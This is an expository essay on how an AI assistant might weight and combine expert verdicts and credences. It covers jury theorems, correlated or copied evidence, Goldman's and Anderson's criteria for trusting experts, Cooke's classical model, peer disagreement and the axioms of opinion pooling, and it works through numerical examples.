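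The third panel is Shapley and Grofman's own example. The two best specialists decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't. This rule is more accurate than either the best specialist alone or a simple majority. Many sets of weights would lead to the same decisions, so an assistant can get some weights quite wrong without changing the result.

An expert's influence depends on who else is on the panel, even though the expert's weight does not. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people have hit rates of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third. If the first person improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes optimal and all three have equal influence, although the other two people's weights haven't changed.

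Two of the assumptions are easy to relax, including the one about prior odds. If nine in ten treatments of this kind have failed, the prior odds that this one works are 1 to 9. If specialists with hit rates of 0.6 then vote 4 to 1 that it works, the probability that it does is 0.27. Even a unanimous yes vote would raise it only to 0.46.

A single hit rate can also mislead. If nine in ten products are safe, a company's hired expert who calls every product safe has a hit rate of 0.9, even though the verdicts provide no evidence of safety. An assistant needs to know how often an expert says "yes" when the answer is "yes" and how often when it is "no". A "yes" vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by the ratio of the first frequency to the second. For the hired expert that ratio is 1, so the vote leaves the odds unchanged.

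### When several votes count as one

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which specialists in the same field rarely satisfy. Suppose all five have a hit rate of 0.6, but the four who said "yes" are repeating one study. Their votes then count as one, which the dissenter's vote cancels, so the probability that "yes" is correct falls from 0.77 to 0.5. If the dissenter's hit rate is 0.9 instead, the probability falls from 0.36 to 0.14.

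The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels.

Shared evidence limits how accurate a group of experts can be, because additional members can correct mistakes in reading the evidence but not flaws in the evidence itself. Suppose the published trials support the right conclusion for four treatments in five and mislead even careful readers about the fifth. Even a very large panel that relies on those trials would be right about 80% of the time.

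Partial copying can also greatly reduce a group's accuracy. Grofman and colleagues describe a group in which each member either follows an opinion leader, with some fixed probability, or decides independently. If everyone's own judgment is right 60% of the time and members follow the leader just 20% of the time, the majority in a very large group is right only about 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each follower's chance of being right drops to 48%, so the majority is almost always wrong too.

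In the same model, followers' votes count for less. Suppose that one of the four "yes" specialists is the leader and each of the other three has a 50% chance of having copied her. After the leader says "yes", a follower also says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.7 if it doesn't. Each follower's vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, instead of by 1.5. After the dissenter's vote, the probability that the treatment works is 0.60, compared with 0.77 if all the specialists had judged independently and 0.5 if the three followers had always copied the leader.

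If k numerical estimates have equally large, normally distributed errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, they are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten estimates are worth about five independent ones, a hundred are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports a set of correlated ones is worth, using yes-or-no reports with a hit rate of 0.65. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 if they are copies. Starting from even odds, the probabilities that the reported answer is correct are 0.86, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65. Most of the benefit of the second and third reports is already lost at a correlation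 of 0.3.

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into roughly independent blocs. The assistant would find the best verdict within each bloc, work out how reliable that verdict is, and weight the bloc as if it were a single voter. For the treatment, the four specialists who rely on one study would form one bloc and the dissenter another.

Dependence between voters can also make unanimity a sign of error. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. When each of the other two is right 80% of the time, a simple majority is right 64% of the time, while a rule that accepts 2-to-1 majorities but rejects unanimous ones is right 68% of the time. This artificial case is an exact example of Dellsén's point that unanimity can be weaker evidence than a majority with some dissent.

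### Web pages and papers as witnesses

An assistant that searches the web will often find the same evidence several times. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated content. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many possible copies.

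They also tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They invented people, made up false claims about them, and showed each model either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. The increase for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant.

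When told in a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story, the two small models hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, which is an overcorrection if one report alone was worth believing 64% of the time. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim, which seems right for a single unverified report about a stranger.

Repetition doesn't sway every model this much. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discounted exact repetitions. But copies can also be reworded. Metales and colleagues had three models reword 200 articles, and their text-matching software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the rewrites. Checking for similar text is a weak defence against repetition now that anyone can reword an article in seconds.

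*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proved that no method based only on the reports can always distinguish copying from independent confirmation, so an assistant also needs to know where the reports came from. Two laboratories that measure the same quantity may publish nearly identical sentences, while two journalists may describe one press release in completely different words.

Bara also tested what happens when a model reads the same evidence repeatedly. With one report, the combined estimate's margin of error included the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from the same evidence and treated as independent, it did so only 26% of the time. A system that has several copies of a model read one clinical trial, then counts their agreement as support, would make this mistake even without using the web.

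The way a system divides up a document can also affect how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same words either as one record or as several. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Search systems often cut long documents into pieces before passing them to a model, so a long paper could gain weight just because it is split into more pieces.

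Telling an assistant to count each source once can make its answers worse if the reports from one source are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on questions for which they could calculate the exact probability. Each question came with three reports from each of two sources, and the models were told to count only the first report from each. When the reports from one source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, but their answers, which had been almost exactly right without it, got worse because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it improved when the reports were copies.

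An assistant should give ten papers that analyse the same patients less weight than ten independent studies, but sometimes more than a single paper. The ten papers share any errors made in recruiting or measuring the patients, but comparing them may reveal errors of analysis. Ten news articles about one of those papers add almost nothing. For a medical question, the assistant could list the trials behind each review or article and give most of the weight to the number and quality of separate trials. Writing "four specialists agree, all relying on the same trial" instead of "four specialists agree" adds only a few words and gives the reader much more information.

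### Majorities and eminent experts

Weighting for accuracy can require overruling the majority. On the panel with one specialist at 0.9 and four at 0.6, it means rejecting the majority view whenever the best specialist dissents. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is simple majority, when it is to follow one expert and when it lies between the two. If verdicts are independent and the prior odds are even, an assistant should follow one person only if that person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined.

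Weighting experts by reliability also differs from siding with the most eminent one. Fame, rank and number of publications are not in the formula, and they should affect an expert's weight only if they predict being right about this kind of question. Six independent specialists with hit rates of 0.6 should outweigh a colleague with a true hit rate of 0.9 if all six disagree with her, because their votes together multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, while hers multiplies them by only 9. Such unanimity is rare, though, and a panel would need about 40 specialists with hit rates of 0.6 to be right as often as she is on her own.

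An expert's eminence can also reduce the value of other people's votes. If a famous cardiologist's former students all agree with her, they may have reached their views independently or learned them from her. If they learned them from her, an assistant that gives her a large weight and then adds their votes in full counts her opinion several times.

### When equal weights do nearly as well

Equal weights lose no accuracy if the experts are similar enough in reliability. On the panel with hit rates from 0.60 to 0.68, the three weakest specialists together outweigh the two strongest, so simple majority is already the optimal rule. Grofman and colleagues report, from work that was then unpublished, that optimal weights also add little to simple majority in large groups. If the votes in a large group are independent and the average voter is more accurate than a coin flip, both methods are nearly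 always right, so weighting can't improve accuracy much. That accuracy isn't guaranteed when the voters share their evidence.

People who combine forecasts have repeatedly found that a simple average is hard to beat, even with weights fitted to each forecaster's past performance. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, since the best weights can't do worse than equal ones. But forecasters have to estimate the best weights, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it.

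Suppose two specialists estimate how many months a treatment adds to patients' lives. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a variance (the average squared error) of 1 for the first specialist and 1.5 for the second. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an expected squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4% worse. If the weight on the first specialist is off by d, the expected squared error rises by 2.5d².

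Equal weights are always off by 0.1 in this example, so estimated weights do better only if they are typically off by less than that. If the specialists' errors are normally distributed and the assistant has about ten past estimates from each specialist, its weights will typically be off by about 0.15. The expected squared error is then about 0.66, higher than for the simple average. The assistant would need more than twenty past estimates from each specialist to match the simple average.

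Correlated errors make the weights even harder to estimate. If the two specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 0.96 and 0.04. If the correlation is 0.9, they are 1.35 and −0.35, so the assistant should subtract 0.35 times the second specialist's estimate. The assistant can't tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 using a short track record, and if it guesses wrong, its estimate could be much worse than the simple average.

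Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose five specialists all have a true hit rate of 0.6 and the assistant has checked each of them on ten past questions. The chance that at least one of them got nine or ten right by luck is 21%. If the assistant took that specialist's hit rate to be 0.9 and correctly put the others at 0.6, it would always follow that specialist. It would then be right 60% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a simple majority. The problem is worse if a specialist got all ten right, because an estimated hit rate of 1 gives an infinite weight.

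Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when hit rates are only estimates, no single weighting rule is best for every panel. With long records, log-odds weights based on the estimates do almost as well as those based on the true hit rates. For short records, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated hit rate minus 0.5. This gives a specialist with nine correct answers out of ten four times the weight of one with six out of ten, compared with more than five times under log-odds, and it stays finite even for a perfect record. However, the assistant then can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

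Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when experts seem similarly reliable or their records are short. They are a poor choice when strong evidence shows a large difference in reliability, since ignoring a specialist's known hit rate of 0.9 lowered the panel's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Equal weights also don't correct for duplicated evidence.

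## Judging experts when their reliability is unknown or disputed

The best weights depend on each expert's hit rate, which an assistant often doesn't know on a contested question. The most direct test of the five specialists would be whether they are right about the treatment, but that is what the user wants to know. An assistant argues in a circle if it decides that "yes" is correct, trusts the four who said "yes" for that reason, and then cites their agreement as support.

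Experts' agreement on other yes-or-no questions can help estimate their reliability, even if nobody ever learns the answers. Two experts with hit rates p and q, whose errors are independent, agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Twice that number, minus 1, equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the three pairs among three experts give three equations for three unknown hit rates. Suppose A agrees with B on 58% of questions and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. If all three are better than chance, A's hit rate must be 0.9 and the others' 0.6. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method of this kind in 1979.

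The method fails badly when one expert copies another. If C repeats whatever B says, they agree on every question, and the same equations give B and C, the two weaker experts, a hit rate of 1 and A a hit rate of 0.58.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. He assumes the layperson has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to rely on them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

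An AI assistant may know far more than this novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the issue from assessing the people who testify about it, and calls assessing the issue extremely unpromising for laypeople because training gives experts a large advantage. An assistant that can read every trial may be at less of a disadvantage, but someone has to measure how well it reads them.

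Arguments rarely help Goldman's novice directly, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. Arguments can help indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other offers no rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, since a coached witness can produce them too. An assistant can check whether a rebuttal addresses the objection and whether a cited paper supports the claim. But anyone with a language model can now write a plausible reply to every objection in minutes, so answering every objection, or failing to, is weaker evidence of how much an expert knows than it was.

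Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that when one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. She can meet this condition by running her own experiment, or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons and finding none. A follower who would agree whether or not the claim is true adds no evidence, however reliable the first expert is. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts are independent unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field so often share influences. An assistant can look for shared data, co-authors and teachers, though it won't see private conversations. Organisers of an open letter can collect hundreds of signatures from people who never examined the evidence.

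Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials therefore can't show that a whole discipline is sound. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise. An assistant can usually confirm a degree or a post, but it will have more trouble detecting purchased authorships in a list of real publications.

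Information about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to give a favourable company-sponsored analysis less weight, though it doesn't prove that the companies' analyses were wrong, since companies may pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. Assistants can read funding disclosures, but experts can leave things out of them, and a rival can hint at a conflict of interest that doesn't exist. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, because there are no unbiased colleagues to compare with.

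Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, but this seems circular again, because the novice has to know whether the expert's earlier answers were right. He replies that some questions become easy with time. Only specialists can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the car runs again after the repair. Once some experts have proved themselves this way, novices have reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend.

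Selective reporting can easily make a track record look better than it is. If 32 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all five right, and that person is the most likely to publicize the result. An assistant should look for all of an expert's dated predictions, including deleted ones that survive in archives, and ignore any that were too vague to be proven wrong.

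### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust, and demonstrates this with global warming. She proposes four assessments:

- Expertise. People rank higher the closer their training and research are to the question, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the field's leaders.
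- Honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents or citing studies that don't support the claim.
- Epistemic responsibility. Responsible experts submit to peer review, share their data and answer objections. Someone who announces results to the press before colleagues can examine them does worse.
- Consensus. Surveys, literature reviews and reports from scientific academies show whether trustworthy experts agree.

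Her test of whether someone has answered an objection requires little knowledge of the subject. In her example, a critic of evolution says that no transitional fossils exist, and a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from four-legged animals to whales. The critic then repeats the original claim. A reader who has never heard of the fossils can see that the critic hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

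Anderson probably underestimates the work involved. Few people learn at school how to detect invented data or survey a scientific literature, and those who already hold a mistaken view may apply the criteria selectively. An assistant can do much of the searching, such as comparing an expert's citations with the cited papers, looking for retractions and checking whether the data are public. But these signs can also be imitated. A journal may claim to review papers without doing so, and a group can publish real data from a badly designed trial.

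Her first criterion is expertise, and she ranks people on it partly by their prizes, grants and citations. These may be a poor guide to who is right when the dispute is about the theory that made the leading experts famous.

The criteria also give limited help when a field is divided, because Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. For the five specialists, an assistant following that advice would report the 4-to-1 split and offer no conclusion. Anderson's other three assessments could still matter. If the dissenter had refused to share her data and ignored every objection, an assistant would have a reason to give her view less weight, whatever her answer was.

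### Cooke's classical model

Goldman's track records exist only if experts happen to have made predictions whose outcomes are now known. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his classical model, which creates a track record deliberately. Analysts have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

The analyst gives every expert the same calibration questions, typically ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose a specialist answers 20 questions about the results of trials they haven't seen. If their uncertainty is well judged, about one true value should fall below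 the low figure, nine between the low figure and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure.

The calibration score measures how compatible the actual counts are with those expectations. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

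The score is the approximate probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges were much too narrow, scores about 0.00014.

Experts could stay calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst can choose the cut-off that makes the combined answer do best on the calibration questions. Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so the second specialist above would have almost no influence, even with ranges half as wide as the first's.

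Cooke includes fairness among the model's principles, meaning that the analyst must not prejudge the experts before processing their answers. This is a procedural standard. Every expert takes the same test under the same rules, but their answers can still get very unequal weights.

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), found this in 32 of 33 studies. This shows little, because the analyst has fitted the weights to those questions. To see how the weights would do on new questions, Colson and Cooke repeatedly set them using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. In these tests, performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies.

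That advantage came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, performance weights had about twice the information of equal weights but about 75% of their calibration score. That may be worthwhile for a best estimate, but someone deciding how high to build a flood wall might prefer the wider, better-calibrated range from equal weights.

An earlier test was less favourable. Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) left out one calibration question at a time in 14 studies and found no significant advantage for performance weights on the omitted questions. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for predicting that question.

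An exam of ten or twenty questions also gives a noisy score, and skill at predicting ordinary trials may not carry over to a dispute about a new mechanism. Whoever writes the questions can favour one side, perhaps without noticing, by choosing topics its members know well. An assistant can't examine the specialists mid-conversation, but it could look for their dated forecasts instead. Its developers can more easily give the exam to the assistant itself, which would help them decide how much its own reading of the evidence should count.

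### Peer disagreement and the assistant's own view

An assistant that has read the trials and formed a view is a party to the dispute. Philosophers have studied such disagreements mainly between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe David Christensen's example, in which friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks that once they learn of the disagreement, both should consider the two figures equally likely.

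Christensen's independence condition says that people should assess explanations for a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter. If two friends calculate different shares of a restaurant bill, one of them would violate this condition by reasoning, "The answer is $43, so my friend must have slipped." Elga's equal weight view, which gives each peer a 50% chance of being right, likewise depends on what they thought of each other before they disagreed.

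The independence condition helps protect an assistant from counting votes twice. Suppose the dissenter is equally likely to have a hit rate of 0.9 or 0.6, while the other four specialists each have 0.6. Her expected hit rate is 0.75, so the four "yes" votes and her "no" give a probability of 0.63 that the treatment works. Because she disagreed with four people who are usually right, the chance that her hit rate is 0.9 falls from 50% to 35%. An assistant might then lower her expected hit rate to 0.70 and recalculate, which would give 0.68. But it would have no new evidence, and would be counting the other four votes twice, first against her answer and then against her reliability.

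On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, the right response to disagreement depends on both the original evidence and what the disagreement reveals about possible mistakes. If two people disagree about a bill that plainly supports an answer of $43, the one who added it up correctly may be entitled to stay more confident than the other. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody needs to become less sure of the sum, and the sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague.

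Kelly's view is more plausible when an assistant can find a definite error. If the dissenter has swapped the treatment and control groups in a table, it would be absurd to keep giving her opinion full weight, yet a strict independence condition seems to require this, because reading the table is part of the disputed reasoning. But an assistant may be just as sure of judgements it makes badly. It could let its own reading change the experts' weights only as far as its tested accuracy on that kind of judgement justifies. The change might be large for swapped columns and very small for a choice between two defensible statistical models.

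Philosophers also dispute whether disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Richard Feldman's uniqueness thesis holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim. If so, two specialists who have read the same trials can't both be justified if one has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.6. If the evidence permits a range of credences, both may have reasoned well, and the assistant has less reason to try to work out which specialist has the weaker judgment.

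### Can accuracy itself require equal weights?

Giving experts equal weight can improve accuracy when nothing distinguishes them. Suppose an assistant plans to report a weighted average of two specialists' credences, and everything it knows about one is also true of the other. Before it sees their answers, it must expect weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to score as well as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Equal weights always give the midpoint of the two reports that those weightings would produce. For any two reports x and y, whatever the true answer, the Brier score of the midpoint equals the average of their two scores minus (x − y)²/4. Lower Brier scores are better, so equal weights have the best expected score.

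If the specialists' credences are 0.8 and 0.1, the unequal weights give a report of 0.59 or 0.31, depending on which specialist gets more weight, and equal weights give 0.45. The equal-weight report scores better than the average of the other two by 0.28²/4, or about 0.02. The same argument works for larger panels. It shows only that equal weights are the best fixed weights for an average, not that averaging is the best way to combine credences.

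Procedural fairness might also require equal weights, but here the reason for them is ignorance about which experts are more reliable. Complete ignorance is rare, since an assistant usually knows at least where the experts work and what they have published. When these clues predict accuracy only weakly, the assistant should move the weights only slightly away from equality.

### When consensus is evidence of truth

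A large majority is often the only evidence an assistant has about expert opinion in a field. Goldman warns against siding with the majority mechanically. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists, because he assumes that their opinions depend more heavily on a few leaders than the scientists' opinions do.

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Researchers can also agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. Miller identifies three conditions that make knowledge the better explanation:

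- Social calibration: the researchers use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Apparent consilience: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
- Social diversity: the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests, so no single bias is likely to explain their agreement.

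For the treatment, an assistant could ask whether all the specialists use "mortality" to mean death from any cause. It could then check whether trials, laboratory work and patient registries all support the majority view, and whether publicly funded researchers agree with those who work for drug companies. If all three were true, the 4-to-1 majority would be more persuasive. Otherwise the agreement would be weaker evidence, though the majority could still be right. Diversity can also be superficial, as when researchers in six countries have the same sponsor.

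### Can models judge expert work well enough to set weights?

An assistant that can recognise good expert work by reading it has less need of track records. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability in AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, who reported strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The models had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

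The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time, or 83% on a stricter measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 60% is only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

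Some of the errors would directly affect an assistant comparing experts. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on those 18 pairs to 47%. An assistant that weighs experts for a user is always answering a question, so it might favour the expert whose answer best fits the question's wording.

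The human labels are uncertain too. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to misreading. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the LessWrong forum objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores.

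A rough calculation shows how little a judge with 60% accuracy could contribute. On a panel with one specialist who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 78.6% of the time. An assistant that instead follows whoever seems best from their work would have to identify the best specialist more than 62% of the time to beat the majority. A judge who gets 60% of pairwise comparisons right would pick the best of five only about 29% of the time, if its errors are normally distributed, and would reach the right answer about 69% of the time. Such a judge might justify adjusting equal weights slightly, but not deferring to one expert.

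Results from other research tasks are not much better. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, and a separate system then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' first choices matched the AI auditors' top choice more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than choosing whichever experiment the model had written first. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an AI judge that used a scoring rubric disagreed with a simpler AI judge on some pairs, and people sided with the rubric judge on 63% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two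 models that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

None of these tests shows how well a model would judge the five specialists. A research proposal is a plan, so it can't be true or false the way a claim about mortality can, and the *TASTE* labels record what researchers preferred, not which projects succeeded. In medicine, developers could test a model more directly by collecting past disputes that later trials settled, giving it only what each side had written before those trials, and counting how often it favoured the side that proved right. They would have to choose disputes settled after the model's training data ends, or it might repeat answers from that data.

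## Rules for combining probabilities, and what their axioms demand

An assistant that knows the specialists' credences as well as their verdicts can combine those credences into a single probability. Philosophers and statisticians call this opinion pooling, which uses a fixed rule to turn several people's credences into one set. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of weights. With equal weights, two common rules combine the five credences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.62, and a third gives 0.91.

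### Three pooling rules

Dietrich and List define the rules in terms of possible worlds, each of which describes one way things might turn out in enough detail to answer every question being considered. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether the treatment works, needs only two worlds, one for each answer. An event is any set of worlds. Below, Pᵢ(A) is expert i's probability for event A, wᵢ is that expert's weight, and P without a number is the pooled probability.

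Linear pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

With equal weights, this is the plain average, 0.62.

Geometric pooling works on worlds. It raises each expert's probability for a world ω to the power of the expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them with a number c so that the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ.

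With equal weights, this gives 0.498 for "yes" and 0.310 for "no" before rescaling, and 0.62 for "yes" afterwards.

Multiplicative pooling leaves out the weights:

P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω).

P₀ is the calibrating function, a fixed set of probabilities that corrects for what the experts believed before they saw their evidence. If it is uniform, giving every world the same probability, it has no effect. The product is then 0.0307 for "yes" and 0.0029 for "no", which rescales to 0.91 for "yes".

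The specialists' odds of "yes" are 4, 4, 4, 1.5 and 1/9. Multiplicative pooling gives the product of these odds, about 10.7, while geometric pooling gives the fifth root of that product, about 1.6. Multiplicative pooling treats each opinion as a separate piece of evidence, so three specialists at 0.8 support "yes" much more strongly than one does. Geometric pooling treats the opinions as five readings of the same evidence and averages them.

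Linear and geometric pooling agree here only by coincidence. If the dissenter lowered her credence from 0.1 to 0.01, the average would barely move, from 0.62 to 0.60, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.50. If she lowered it to 0, the geometric and multiplicative pools would both be 0, whatever the other four believed. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2016) defends this for rational experts, because someone who is certain presumably has decisive evidence. Real experts often say "there is no chance" without decisive evidence, so an assistant that multiplies credences shouldn't take such statements literally. If two experts are certain of opposite answers, neither the geometric nor the multiplicative rule gives an answer.

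### Two axioms that lead to averaging

One way to choose a rule is to decide which conditions, or axioms, it should satisfy. Two of them seem modest:

- Eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. In symbols, each event A has a function D such that P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).
- Unanimity preservation: if the experts agree about everything, the pool agrees with them. In symbols, if P₁ = … = Pₙ, then P = P₁.

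János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that when there are more than two possible worlds, only linear pooling satisfies both axioms.

The proof relies mainly on the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and every expert gives B a probability of 0. By unanimity preservation and independence, the pool also gives B a probability of 0. "A or B" then has the same probabilities as A, both from the experts and in the pool, so the same function D must apply to both events. Repeating this step shows that D applies to every event. If x and y list the experts' probabilities for two mutually exclusive events, then D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). Among functions whose values stay between 0 and 1, only weighted sums satisfy this equation, and unanimity preservation makes the weights add up to 1.

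The argument fails for a single yes-or-no question, because there are only two worlds and "A or B" is always certain. Geometric pooling therefore also satisfies both axioms in that case. The theorem applies only when a question has at least three possible answers, such as whether the treatment lowers mortality, has no effect or raises it.

It also means that an expert's weight can't vary with the event. Suppose a cardiologist gives probabilities of 0.6 to lower mortality, 0.3 to no effect and 0.1 to higher mortality, and a toxicologist gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An assistant might reasonably trust the cardiologist more about benefits and the toxicologist more about harms, and give the better judge a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 each time. The pooled probabilities are 0.52, 0.30 and 0.42, which add up to 1.24. Rescaling them to add up to 1 cuts "no effect" to 0.24, although both experts gave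 it 0.30.

An assistant can still use different weights for questions that have no logical connection, such as whether the treatment works and whether a river will flood, because no answer to one contradicts an answer to the other. Dietrich and List (2017) study such lists of questions in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. For example, a committee may want the probability of a blizzard and of an interest-rate rise but have no use for the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". Dietrich and List show that averaging remains the only option for a large class of lists, but that many others permit non-linear rules.

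### Changing the list of questions

Eventwise independence prevents agenda manipulation, which means influencing the answer to one question by adding or removing others. McConway proved that a rule satisfies the axiom exactly when its answer to each question doesn't depend on which other questions are asked.

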